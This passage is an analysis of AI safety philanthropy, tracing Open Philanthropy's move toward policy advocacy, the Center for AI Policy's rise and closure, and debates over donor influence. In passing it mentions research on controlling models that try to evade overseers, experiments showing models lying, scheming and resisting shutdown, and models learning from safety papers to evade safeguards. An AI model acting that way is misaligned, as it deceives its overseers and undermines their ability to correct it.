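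By the following March, Berger was less hopeful, reporting in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that there had been less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023 (Berger, 2025). California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before releasing a model. The US Senate's much-discussed forums on AI had led to no meaningful legislation. An organised lobby against AI safety regulation had also appeared, on a scale Berger had not predicted.

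He wondered whether safety advocates had caused some of this themselves. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy review, he suggested that the original version of the California bill had mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. He also thought that the hostility of open-source developers had been damaging and perhaps avoidable, given how much safety research had gained from models that anyone can download.

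Even if a law would do good, a campaign for it can do harm by creating opponents who go on to defeat the next good law. This is a second kind of sign uncertainty, which Muehlhauser's 2020 example did not separate from the first. More research on the law would not remove this risk, which depends on how the campaign is run and who feels threatened by it. But once one side has a well-funded lobby, staying silent is also riskier than it used to be. Berger did not make this argument in March 2025, when he called progress on policy "disappointing", found technical safety research increasingly fruitful, and regretted not having expanded the technical grants sooner.

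A reader of that review would have expected additional funding to go to a laboratory, but the policy work was also growing in smaller ways. Muehlhauser's team had issued its first open call for proposals, covering six subject areas, and Open Philanthropy was about to hire its own director of government relations.

### The case to other donors

In autumn 2025 Open Philanthropy published three articles on AI and technological progress. The first argued that companies have only weak commercial reasons to invest in preventing the worst outcomes from AI. In the second, Berger and Oehlsen went further on policy than anyone had in 2020. They wrote that governments had many policy tools that they "can and should use right now". They valued efforts to make the public aware of the risks and proposals to require safety practices of large AI developers, and named two bills, the federal Preserving American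 Dominance in AI Act and California's SB 53. They remained sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks, and often thought that proposals aimed at smaller harms were too restrictive.

This was an endorsement of binding legislation, but not a statement that Open Philanthropy had paid for campaigns. Berger and Oehlsen noted that the funder had supported only some of the work on their list, and they did not identify which.

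Coefficient Giving made the plainest statement about advocacy in the third article, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2 October 2025). It said that progress in AI had "increased political appetite for related advocacy and communications", and that this had led to many promising new initiatives. This seems to conflict with Berger's report in March that the appetite for policy was shrinking. The two claims could both be true if interest recovered during 2025, or if more people wanted to campaign while legislators stayed reluctant. The funder gave no evidence for the increase, and it had a reason to describe the opportunities favourably because it was writing for people who might give $250,000 a year or more.

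The article illustrated what philanthropy could achieve with nine kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had funded:

- **Visibility:** tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, public data on AI trends from the research group Epoch AI, and CSET's data on AI and chip supply chains.
- **Safeguards:** Redwood Research's methods for keeping control of a model that tries to evade its overseers, tools for checking AI-written code, and early policy research on chips and model security at RAND and the Center for a New American Security.
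- **Capacity:** scholarships and career grants, the MATS research programme, and online courses that had enrolled more than 4,500 people.

None of the nine is a law that grantees had campaigned for. Several are research behind the 2023 ideas on chip security features, protecting models from theft and testing them before release. California's governor had signed SB 53 only three days before the article, which may have been too late to include it. In March 2026, Berger wrote Coefficient Giving's letter for 2025 and counted City of Yes, New York City's zoning reform, and California's SB 79 among the funder's biggest wins. For AI, he claimed credit for having started the field but mentioned no law, although SB 53 was by then in force.

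The October article does suggest one reason for keeping some distance. Open Philanthropy argued that the source of a policy group's money affects its influence, so a group working on European policy benefits from recognisably European donors. Some conservative groups were also a poor fit for Good Ventures. Many of the best grantees wanted only a minority of their income from any single source, so each dollar from another donor could allow Good Ventures to give roughly one more. Part of the case for advocacy was therefore that other donors should help fund it. This concern about funding sources might lead Open Philanthropy to avoid presenting an AI law as its own achievement, though it has done so with housing.

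### Political will and quiet work

Muehlhauser was blunter in informal remarks, made in a personal capacity while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still a draft. He thought that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should argue for that view loudly and repeatedly, because a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to action that would really reduce the risk. But he warned against expecting too much from public argument, because the evidence about the risks was still unclear, AI had automated little of the economy, and its failures had killed few people. He judged that most concrete progress came from dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes.

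His examples of that progress were the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft EU code, companies' own safety policies, the export controls on chips and some technical research. Three of the five were government actions, and officials rarely take such actions without someone persuading them. So his remarks favour quiet advocacy over public advocacy, rather than research over advocacy. He thought public advocacy might be necessary but was far from enough.

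This reasoning has a gap. If political will has been scarce, nearly all past progress would have come from people who didn't need it, regardless of what a public campaign might have achieved. Quiet successes are therefore good evidence that quiet work can succeed, but weak evidence about what would happen if voters put real pressure on politicians. A donor who took the first half of Muehlhauser's diagnosis seriously would want to find out what that pressure could achieve.

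### From open calls to looking for founders

Late in 2025, shortly after the renaming, Muehlhauser set out to hire recruiters for what his team calls active grantmaking. Staff decide what project is missing, search for someone who could lead it, and persuade that person to take the money and build it, adjusting the plan to the founder's strengths and views. In ordinary grantmaking, they assess applications and renewals. Muehlhauser said the active approach was needed because neither his team nor other funders received promising applications for most of the work they wanted done.

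The first gap on his list was policy development, advice and advocacy in important countries that the field had neglected. He also wanted groups to develop and advocate for better model specifications, the documents in which a company sets out how its AI should behave. This advocacy would be aimed at companies, so tax limits on lobbying would hardly matter. Most of the other gaps were practical, such as software to stop the theft of models, systems for reporting incidents, and technology for verifying international treaties. The funder was now prepared to start advocacy work from scratch, along with many other kinds of work.

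The open call for AI governance proposals closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving explained in its *Request for Proposals* that it was moving staff time from the call to finding and filling gaps itself, and that it still expected its giving for AI governance to grow. At about the same time, Muehlhauser's team advertised for someone to develop a strategy for funding communications and to help grantees with their own, according to Jobright's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*. Hiring for this role suggests that the funder actively supported advocacy.

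Active grantmaking relies more on the funder's own judgment. Open Philanthropy could make its early flexible grants without deciding who was right, but to commission an advocacy group, it must first decide that the group's goal is worth achieving. In his letter for 2025, Berger said he wanted staff to take responsibility for whole problems and recruit founders, but he warned of a related danger, the "strategic funder" who believes he has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

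### Watney's team

The funder's choice of Caleb Watney to run US AI policy grants from July 2026 suggests that it now prefers advocacy that develops policies and takes them to officials. The Institute for Progress, which he had co-led, specialises in this work. On joining, he told Coefficient Giving that philanthropy should help to keep "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and bring in people who can evaluate them.

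In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney explained that he is wary of relying entirely on one law because it is hard to know which technical limits a government should enforce today. Two or three years earlier, he recalled, AI safety researchers had broadly agreed that models should be trained on the field's own papers. The emerging view was now the opposite, because a model can learn from those papers how to evade the safeguards they describe. A law requiring such training would have made the mistake hard to reverse.

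Watney shares much of Muehlhauser's doubt from 2020 but draws a different conclusion. Since nobody knows which rules will be right, he would build institutions that can notice and correct mistakes. His examples include more expertise in Congress, independent auditors of AI companies, and a body to investigate AI accidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. The last two resemble the sixth and tenth of the 2023 ideas. His examples do not include licences for frontier models, the most demanding of those ideas. On a Lawfare podcast, Watney similarly argued that "boring" matters such as congressional expertise may affect AI more than rules that make headlines.

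Watney also expects the law to change in bursts. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act soon after the attacks of September 2001, and within a year of Sputnik the US had created NASA and what became the military research agency DARPA. A cyberattack or a sudden advance by a Chinese laboratory could prompt similar action on AI. Legislators will then take whatever proposals are available, so Watney wants the details and legislative language ready, along with relationships with members of Congress and their staff. This is similar to the Nunn-Lugar case, except that Watney would also build political support in advance.

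Watney thought there was essentially no downside to a well-funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for assessing AI models. He estimated that a center able to carry out President Trump's AI plan would cost about $84 million a year, and he blamed its lack of money largely on inertia and low political interest. Only Congress can appropriate the money, so a group that wants the center better funded will have to advocate for it and eventually lobby legislators. This goal is less controversial than a licensing law and probably less likely to backfire, so it suits a funder that worries about doing harm.

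The new team's recruitment fits this approach. Zachary Atran joined as an adviser on US AI policy in March 2026, after advising Democratic congressman Ted Lieu on AI, according to Coefficient Giving's page *Zachary Atran*. The funder also advertised for people who understand how civil society coalitions form and can build bipartisan support that survives a change of power, in *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, with applications due by 2 August. It wanted grantmakers who could identify organisations that ought to exist and find founders for them. The advertisement names no AI bill, though it lists SB 79, the California housing law, among the funder's successes.

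Berger's more recent remarks were about oversight. In Smith's September 2026 interview for Semafor, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said that what his colleagues had predicted years earlier was now happening. He argued that philanthropy was a natural source of guardrails because government would not move as fast and AI companies should not necessarily regulate themselves. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) summarised his position as paying for public goods until regulators are ready. This position supports funding outside auditors but does not settle whether to campaign for regulation.

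### How much of a change this was

Muehlhauser's 2020 position already allowed advocacy for goals that his team had come to believe in. By October 2025 the funder's leaders were naming bills they considered valuable, so the change was in their confidence about goals. They never said how confident they needed to be, what share of the budget should go to campaigns, or which research had settled the matter. The clearest reason they gave was that officials had become more willing to listen and more people wanted to campaign.

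Other explanations are plausible but are inferences. One is that the funder had to answer the new lobby against regulation. Another is that shorter forecasts for transformative AI made waiting riskier. In his letter for 2025, Berger wrote that leaders were paying closer attention to such forecasts and that a colleague, Claire Zabel, was preparing projects in case they prove right, but he did not connect this with advocacy. A third is that new donors could pay for political work that the Good Ventures Foundation legally cannot, though the Action Fund had always been able to fund it. Berger also wrote in that letter that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well and supports a range of approaches. If so, advocacy was one more approach, and these statements do not imply that research had to shrink to make room for it.

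## The case for funding far more advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe has made the most detailed case that Open Philanthropy funded too little advocacy, and too late. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied the US Congress for binding laws on AI safety. In May and June 2025, after Open Philanthropy and several other funders had turned CAIP down, he published seven forum posts, collected as *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He argued that the field had plenty of good policy ideas and hardly anyone to promote them, so funders should immediately move money from research to advocacy. As a start, he wanted them to double or triple the budget of every existing advocacy group.

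Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but he also knew unusually well how AI safety funders treat an advocacy group, because he had applied to nearly all the large ones.

### What CAIP did

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It was a 501(c)(4), so it could lobby without limit. Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, joined to write legislation and ended up running the group. It averaged about six full-time staff and didn't reach ten until January 2025, with two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress.

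Its main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024. The bill had four main parts:

- **Audits.** Developers of the most advanced models would have to pay for private audits, and a small new federal office could block a release if it found the audit inadequate.
- **Liability.** Model developers, plug-in makers and users who together caused a catastrophe could each be liable for all of the damage.
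- **Hardware.** The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and check who their customers were. Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter.
- **Emergency powers.** The government could act immediately against an AI system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

A second version, in April 2025, relied more on private auditors and less on officials, to make it easier for Republicans to support. Green-Lowe estimated that such a regime would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion.

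All four parts of the bill had counterparts in Muehlhauser's 2023 list, so CAIP was campaigning for much of what Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy grants had tentatively proposed. Its disagreement with Open Philanthropy was probably not about which laws would be good.

By spring 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional staff and hosted 20 events. Three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because doing so would break Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check the claim. CAIP was also the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe thought it absurd that nobody else had endorsed such an uncontroversial bill. It is his best example of an easy opportunity that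 the field missed.

### Why the money ran out

CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. It raised that easily in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month.

Green-Lowe published Open Philanthropy's final refusal email in full. In it, the funder's staff praised CAIP's thinking on policy and said its lobbying record was better than they had first thought. But they still doubted its "political aptitudes" and concluded that it did not clear their "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, which had few donors because of their tax treatment and the political sensitivities. They added that several other groups were now doing great work, and that an ordinary charity could do much of what CAIP did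 well, such as developing detailed proposals and educating policymakers.

This group was refused for reasons specific to it. By then, Good Ventures had followed Open Philanthropy's recommendation and made a significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a larger advocacy group in Washington. An Open Philanthropy employee, writing in a personal capacity when CAIP was newer, had also mentioned funding advocacy by the Institute for Progress and the policy writer Sam Hammond, and thought CAIP was "doing good work so far". The funder declined other policy work too, and Muehlhauser complained in his quick takes about growing misconceptions about what his colleagues funded and why. Still, an especially high bar for every 501(c)(4) is a general policy, and it most disadvantages groups that exist to pass laws.

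Other funders gave less explanation. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI risk, told CAIP that it knew of too many promising AI policy opportunities for its donors to fund them all. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, sent a form rejection in 2024. One of its managers later told Green-Lowe that CAIP seemed to blur the difference between unreliable AI and AI that exterminates humanity, and might sacrifice honesty for influence.

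Green-Lowe then appealed to the public for donations. One reader replied that large funders usually know more than small donors and rarely publish their criticisms, so a group that all of them have passed over is a risky choice. Another was reluctant to give alone, since the money would be wasted if the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed anyway. A third gave $10,000. The appeal didn't raise enough, and CAIP ceased most of its operations in June 2025. It kept a confidential service for reviewing bills and a grassroots network, and estimated that a restart would take $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

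A former CAIP researcher later wrote an account of the closure that was more critical of CAIP than Green-Lowe had been. It said that CAIP had hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise, and that its lack of clear direction contributed to the early departure of two founding members. The researcher began by believing that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. After people who knew the funding world said that CAIP's own shortcomings mattered more, the researcher gave those shortcomings more weight, but still thought that funders set the bar too high. Nobody consulted for the account thought CAIP had done net harm, but the researcher said "we don't really know" whether it had done much good.

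### Three researchers for every advocate

CAIP's failure doesn't settle whether Green-Lowe was right about the field. He starts from the claim that good proposals don't reach lawmakers without help. He estimated that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. He also listed eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to Congress.

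A commenter objected that a policy pipeline should work this way. A few policies probably matter far more than the rest, and many promising ones turn out to be impractical or harmful, so most should be dropped before anyone drafts them. That is a good reason not to count all eleven orphaned policies as failures, but it doesn't explain why the best of them had no champions in Congress like the two senators behind the Nunn-Lugar Act. Green-Lowe seems right on this point. The harder question is how many people should work on research and how many on advocacy.

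To count researchers and advocates, he went through the websites of US organisations working on AI governance and their employees' LinkedIn pages. He counted anyone with a title such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and anyone in government relations, communications or engagement as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did, and left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most academics and his own staff. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

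The ratio stays close to 3 to 1 under some obvious corrections. Counting all ten CAIP staff as advocates would lower it to 3.1. Green-Lowe still got nearly 3 to 1 when he assumed that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professional advocates. The larger weakness is that he classified people by job title, so a policy analyst who briefs Senate offices every week counts as a researcher. Such jobs are common in Washington think tanks. He also kept the list private, though he offered to show it to people with specific concerns.

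The former CAIP researcher roughly estimated from public grant records that less than 2% of AI safety money went to direct advocacy of the kind 501(c)(4) groups do. Allowing for unreported grants, the researcher was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone who knew the field guessed 2.5%, which would be about $20 million a year out of perhaps $800 million. These figures cover all funders and include technical research in the total, so they can't show how Open Philanthropy divided its policy budget.

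Green-Lowe thought the ratio was backwards because research helps only by making advocates more effective. It makes sense to employ a full-time surveyor for 1,000 builders, but it would be crazy for two. If the total benefit is *a* × *q*, where *a* is the number of advocates and *q* is the value of each one's work, then an extra advocate adds *q*. An extra researcher must raise *q* by a fraction 1/*a* to match that, which is nearly 2% with 56 advocates. The two-hundredth researcher in a field probably doesn't often raise it that much.

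But the comparison with building assumes that more houses are always good. If advocates are promoting a harmful law, *q* is negative and each additional advocate does more harm, while a study that exposes the mistake could be worth more than all of them. The staffing argument works only if somebody already knows which laws would help, which is what Muehlhauser originally doubted.

### Whether research had done its job

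Green-Lowe addressed this doubt in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), the fourth of his posts. He thought deep uncertainty was reasonable only at the start of a field. By then, he argued, researchers understood why AI systems might seek power, and experiments had shown models lying, scheming and resisting shutdown. He wanted developers to be required to check with at least one other party, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. He thought Muehlhauser's "tentative" support for such policies was no longer appropriate.

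He backed this with a calculation. If a human life is worth $1 million, a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion, about a thousand times what he expected his bill to cost the industry in a year. Compliance costs are therefore a poor reason to reject a law that really does reduce the risk. But neither the calculation nor evidence that AI is dangerous shows that a particular law would reduce the risk.

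*Position* (2024), a paper on technical research for AI governance, warns that badly designed registration, disclosure and pre-market approval requirements could fail to make products safe, burden research and favour large companies over new entrants. Green-Lowe's reply on the last point is convincing for the few companies he wanted to regulate, since a developer that spends a billion dollars on computing can afford a million-dollar audit. He said less about whether auditors would know what to look for.

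A funder could avoid part of this dispute by campaigning for laws that make AI's risks easier to identify and study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that the first AI laws should do this, and it lists 15 regulatory goals of that kind. A duty to report accidents, for instance, would produce knowledge that no think tank can get by itself. A funder could support such laws while still quite unsure about licensing, and someone who doubts whether regulation helps has an additional reason to want them.

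### How short timelines cut both ways

The other reason to act immediately was that AI might advance too quickly to allow time for more research. Green-Lowe estimated that a federal bill with enthusiastic support from both parties in May 2025 would still need at least six to nine months to pass. The responsible agency would then need several months to hire staff and several more to write rules, which would take effect a few months later, in about October 2027. Without that support, advocates might first need three years to build a movement, in which case the rules would not begin to change companies' behaviour until 2030.

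He compared this with forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028. If those forecasts are right, new research has little time to have an effect, but by his timetable a campaign begun in 2025 would also finish too late. Short timelines are a strong argument for having started years earlier. For a funder deciding in 2025, the argument from timelines supports an ordinary campaign only if superintelligence does not arrive until the 2030s, or if something forces Congress to move much faster.

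Green-Lowe was counting on the latter. In a comment under the post, he said CAIP's strategy was primarily to have a bill ready, make staffers familiar with it and wait for a crisis. He thought the field had wasted such an opening in the spring of 2023, when Congress was alarmed about AI and safety advocates had neither a concrete bill nor a political network. Watney's plan for the funder's US portfolio a year later was much the same, though he had less demanding laws in mind. This strategy needs a few skilled people who stay in Washington for years, but it is less clear that everybody's budget needs to triple.

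### How advocacy can backfire

According to the account of CAIP's closure, funders were also cautious because advocacy can do lasting damage and because a weak group can take up time and goodwill that a better one needs.

Green-Lowe thought advocates could easily avoid incompetence if they stayed calm, listened, were polite and insisted on sponsors from both parties for any bill they endorsed. Green-Lowe also thought about four hours of training would rid most of them of partisan habits such as comparing AI to global warming. This advice is sensible, but it does more to prevent bad manners than poor judgment. In *tlevin's Shortform*, Trevor Levin, who helps allocate Open Philanthropy's money for AI governance, worried that some people in AI safety relied too much on the idea that radical demands make moderate ones look reasonable. Levin argued that such demands can also make allies look unreasonable,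 whereas small victories are hard to reverse and make the next step smaller. Levin knew of little systematic evidence on either side. One commenter replied that several of the boldest interventions on AI, such as the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in development, seemed to have made more people take the risks seriously.

The main example in the debate over partisanship is the Biden administration's executive order on AI. A commenter on Green-Lowe's post argued that AI safety had been fairly neutral politically until the administration adopted some of the advocates' technocratic proposals, which was enough to turn Republicans against them. Green-Lowe agreed that pursuing an executive order without Republican support had been careless, but thought the hostility was shallow. Another commenter noted that congressional Republicans were already working on protection for AI whistleblowers.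 Berger had counted the order among the achievements to which Open Philanthropy's grantees contributed. If the order did cause the damage, the damage came from quiet persuasion inside one administration, without a public campaign, so avoiding loud advocates is evidently not enough to keep an issue from becoming partisan.

A flawed law is a more serious worry. Green-Lowe chose Congress partly because it rarely repeals laws, but that would also make a bad law hard to remove. CAIP's bill included a reasonable precaution, an office whose only job would be to keep the technical thresholds up to date, and the former CAIP researcher suggested that critics could ask for an expiry date. These measures reduce the risk of a lasting mistake, but advocates often have to bargain away parts of a bill and might lose these safeguards.

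Waiting does not make opponents go away. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists working in 2024 for four companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI. Most of them would have had jobs without any AI safety bill, and they would notice one whenever it was introduced. He concluded that advocates reveal opposition more than they create it. That is probably true of the companies, but less obviously true of the academics and open-source developers whom Berger thought California's vetoed bill had needlessly antagonised.

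On goodwill, the former CAIP researcher argued that one group's meeting usually makes the next group's easier. Representative Bill Foster came to CAIP's demonstration of AI risks in February 2025 and later attended other AI safety events. This is weak evidence, but the claim that one group's meeting makes the next group's harder has no better support.

### Judging advocates

Green-Lowe's last complaint was about how Open Philanthropy evaluated grants. Before CAIP, he had helped run competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 counties. Under a written scoring scheme, programmes could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments they had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Open Philanthropy had published criteria for AI governance grants, including track record and strategic judgment, but it assessed them "holistically" and gave CAIP no scores. Green-Lowe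 asked how many meetings or amended bills CAIP should have produced for $2 million, but never found out.

He sent drafts to the five largest institutional funders. Several people corrected facts, but nobody gave him the explanation he wanted. One Long-Term Future Fund manager told him that no functional fund in the world had formalised criteria. Another had once liked the idea of scoring every grant by how much it reduced the chance of catastrophe, but had since decided that this was too difficult to estimate correctly and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgment.

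Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a writer on politics, gave the best general defence of that view in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011). A campaign's outcome depends on events, allies and opponents who adapt, so good campaigns often fail and poor ones sometimes succeed. Teles and Schmitt advised funders to judge the advocates more than the campaign, by whether an organisation reads politics well, adapts and has real influence. They thought this took trained judgment more than a formula.

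Green-Lowe's own example supports them. In 2001 well-funded groups campaigned for President Bush's tax cuts and for a Patients' Bill of Rights. The tax cuts passed, but the attacks of 11 September ended serious discussion of the other bill. If donors were judged by laws passed, those who funded the tax cut campaign would look wise and those who funded the other would look foolish. Judging them by the amount of activity they funded is no better. If CAIP spent $2 million and held 406 meetings, each meeting cost about $5,000, but nobody can tell from that figure whether the meetings were worth the money.

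A lobbying group has no real equivalent to the beds an inspector can count in a homeless shelter. But Green-Lowe accepted that funders should overrule a score when they could explain why, and written reasons would at least let them check their judgment later. CAIP might not have liked the results of more formal scoring, since the informal process that ended its funding in 2025 had also brought in those six-figure cheques the year before.

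If judging advocates takes trained judgment, it matters who does it, and Green-Lowe's criticism of the funders' staffing is his most persuasive. He reviewed the published biographies of staff at the five funders and found one clear expert in political advocacy. He gave partial credit to 15 others with some political experience, which brought the total to the equivalent of 5 political experts and 19 researchers. He chose the weights himself and left out the outside advisers whom funders consult. Even so, a funder that rejects a group for its "political aptitudes" needs people who can recognise them, and Open Philanthropy hired an experienced political expert only in April 2025, shortly after it had decided against CAIP.

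### Housing and farm animals

Open Philanthropy had funded advocates in other fields for about a decade by then, and that record provides some evidence of whether advocacy works and whether the funder can choose good advocacy to support.

Housing in the early 2010s resembled AI in 2025 as Green-Lowe saw it. Berger recalled in his letter for 2025 that many academics believed zoning rules raised housing costs, but almost no organisers were making that case to officials. His early grants were small, but they made Open Philanthropy the housing reform movement's biggest funder. He credits its grantees with reforms in California and New York that he expects to allow hundreds of thousands of new homes.

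In farm animal welfare, he credits the funder's work with improving the lives of more than 3 billion animals, largely through campaigns that won corporate commitments. He projects another 10 billion over the next decade if the reforms last.

Both claims are the funder's own. The laws and corporate commitments are real, and they came after the grants, but the letter does not establish how much would have happened without the money. High rents might have pushed legislators towards similar laws, and some companies might have changed their suppliers anyway. Comparing states with and without funded housing groups would help, as would interviewing the legislators who changed their votes. The animal claim is somewhat easier to believe, because others can check whether a company made a public promise soon after a campaign against it. However, the count of animals doesn't measure how much each animal's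 life improved.

Neither success depended on a grantmaker with the political experience Green-Lowe wanted. Berger had started out researching new causes. Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard to run its farm animal grants in 2015, when he was only a couple of years out of law school, and worried publicly at the time that he might lack experience. Political veterans may be useful, but these cases suggest that a funder can pick good advocates without many of them.

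The differences between AI and these causes mostly favour caution. Housing campaigners could rely on broad academic agreement about the direction of reform, but AI campaigners have no such agreement behind measures as strong as licensing. Cities and states can also try different housing rules and amend them, while CAIP wanted a single federal regime.

The politics are also harder. As Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* explains, a law against future risks imposes costs immediately and, even if it works, is unlikely to make anyone's life noticeably better in the near term. A housing law, by contrast, eventually gives voters homes.

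AI campaigners could put pressure on companies directly, as farm animal campaigners do, and Green-Lowe agreed that boycotts, lawsuits and industry standards were worth pursuing. But each food company that changes its practices helps the animals in its own supply chain, whatever its competitors do. With AI, he pointed out, a single developer that refuses to join a voluntary standard can still build the dangerous system. AI campaigners therefore have a stronger reason than animal campaigners to want binding laws, though a mistaken law would probably do more harm in AI.

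The housing grants Berger is proudest of were small, early and aimed at a goal researchers already supported. The closest equivalents in AI are modest measures such as whistleblower protection, incident reporting and the DNA screening bill that only CAIP endorsed. Open Philanthropy's history is a good argument for having funded advocates of these measures sooner, but a much weaker argument for tripling the budget of every group in the field.

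## The objection that one donor has too much influence on AI policy

In October 2023, when CAIP was four months old, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy already had a great deal of influence in Washington. The story prompted the accusation that one couple's fortune had too much influence on AI policy, much of it through fellowships and think tanks. Green-Lowe later made the opposite accusation, that Open Philanthropy was paying for too little persuasion.

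Critics have made several complaints that are easy to confuse, though a person could accept any one of them and reject the rest. Some object that the influence on officials is indirect and hard to see. Others object to the money, because people close to the funder have had financial or family ties to AI companies. A third complaint is that worry about a future catastrophe distracts governments from harm that AI does now.

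In October 2025 Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked new donors to correct its blind spots. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes this acknowledgement. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, so some of the careful journalism about the funder's ties depends on its money.

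### Fellows in government offices

The Politico story was largely about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in government. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon trains fellows, most of them with backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. It then helps them find posts for one or two years in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments such as Defense, and think tanks such as RAND and the Brookings Institution. Horizon's case for this is that policymakers struggle to keep up with new technology and need staff who understand it. Open Philanthropy was its first funder and gave it $2.9 million to start, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. (Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to use evidence and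 reason to do the most good. Open Philanthropy's founders and many of its early staff were sympathetic to it.)

Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and called this influence covert. It is hard to justify calling the funding covert, since Open Philanthropy kept a public database of its grants at the time. The word fits the fellows' daily work better, because outsiders can't see what a fellow advises a senator to do.

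The ethical problem is that a private donor pays fellows to do work similar to that of congressional aides, and the donor may have views on the bills the office is writing. Congress pays the aides, who work for a member whom voters can remove. Muehlhauser had published his twelve policy ideas, including licences for frontier models, six months before the Politico story. Even a scrupulous fellow might hesitate to tell a senator that one of those ideas is bad, particularly if the same donor is likely to fund the fellow's next employer.

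Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. According to The New American, a conservative magazine hostile to the funder, he said Horizon's founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing the fellows. Politico noted that federal legislation allows Horizon to pay fellows who work in the government.

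If Levine was right, Open Philanthropy could not have chosen an ally and placed them in a particular senator's office, but it could still influence who advises Congress. It paid for a programme that its own consultants had started, in subjects it considered important, and it could reasonably expect many applicants to share its concerns. Berger was candid about a similar hope in September 2026, when he told Smith that the experts philanthropy pays for now are the kind of people regulators could hire later.

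How objectionable this is depends on what the fellows do. Explaining to a committee how developers test a model is close to the training Open Philanthropy had funded at the Wilson Center. Drafting a licensing requirement is different, because the sponsor's head of AI policy grants had publicly favoured one. Congress could forbid fellows to work on any policy their sponsor has taken a position on, but Muehlhauser's list covers so much of AI policy that this rule would keep Horizon's AI fellows away from most of the work they came to do.

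A fellow can also work in an office without changing a bill. To show that the donor's money changed one, an investigator would need to compare drafts from before and after the fellow's advice and know what the member already wanted. This can be hard, as with export controls on chips, which both effective altruists and national security hawks tend to support, according to the Washington Examiner. If an office with a Horizon fellow backs tighter controls, the fellow may have persuaded the member, or the member may already have agreed with the hawks.

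### Grants, shares and family ties

The oldest financial tie is to OpenAI. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) repeats the reported figure of $30 million for Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to the company, then a nonprofit. As a donation, the grant gave the funder no shares to profit from, but it came with a close relationship. Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

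The ties to Anthropic are more personal. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has said he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, was once a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and, Transformer reports, led the latest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Muehlhauser also held an unpaid seat on Anthropic's board.

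Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which matters more for the charge of self-interest. In a post on X, the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) alleged that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, where they had grown from $500 million to over $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now made up most of the portfolio. The early investment is well known, but the $7.7 billion figure comes only from Bass. It is not absurd, since it would have been about 2% of Anthropic at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, and less if the price had risen since.

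Bass also claimed that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, is on Anthropic's payroll. But METR told Transformer that its policy is to take no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has turned down donations to stay impartial. Epoch AI, by contrast, accepts money from large AI companies, and the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI have published no policy on gifts from these companies' employees.

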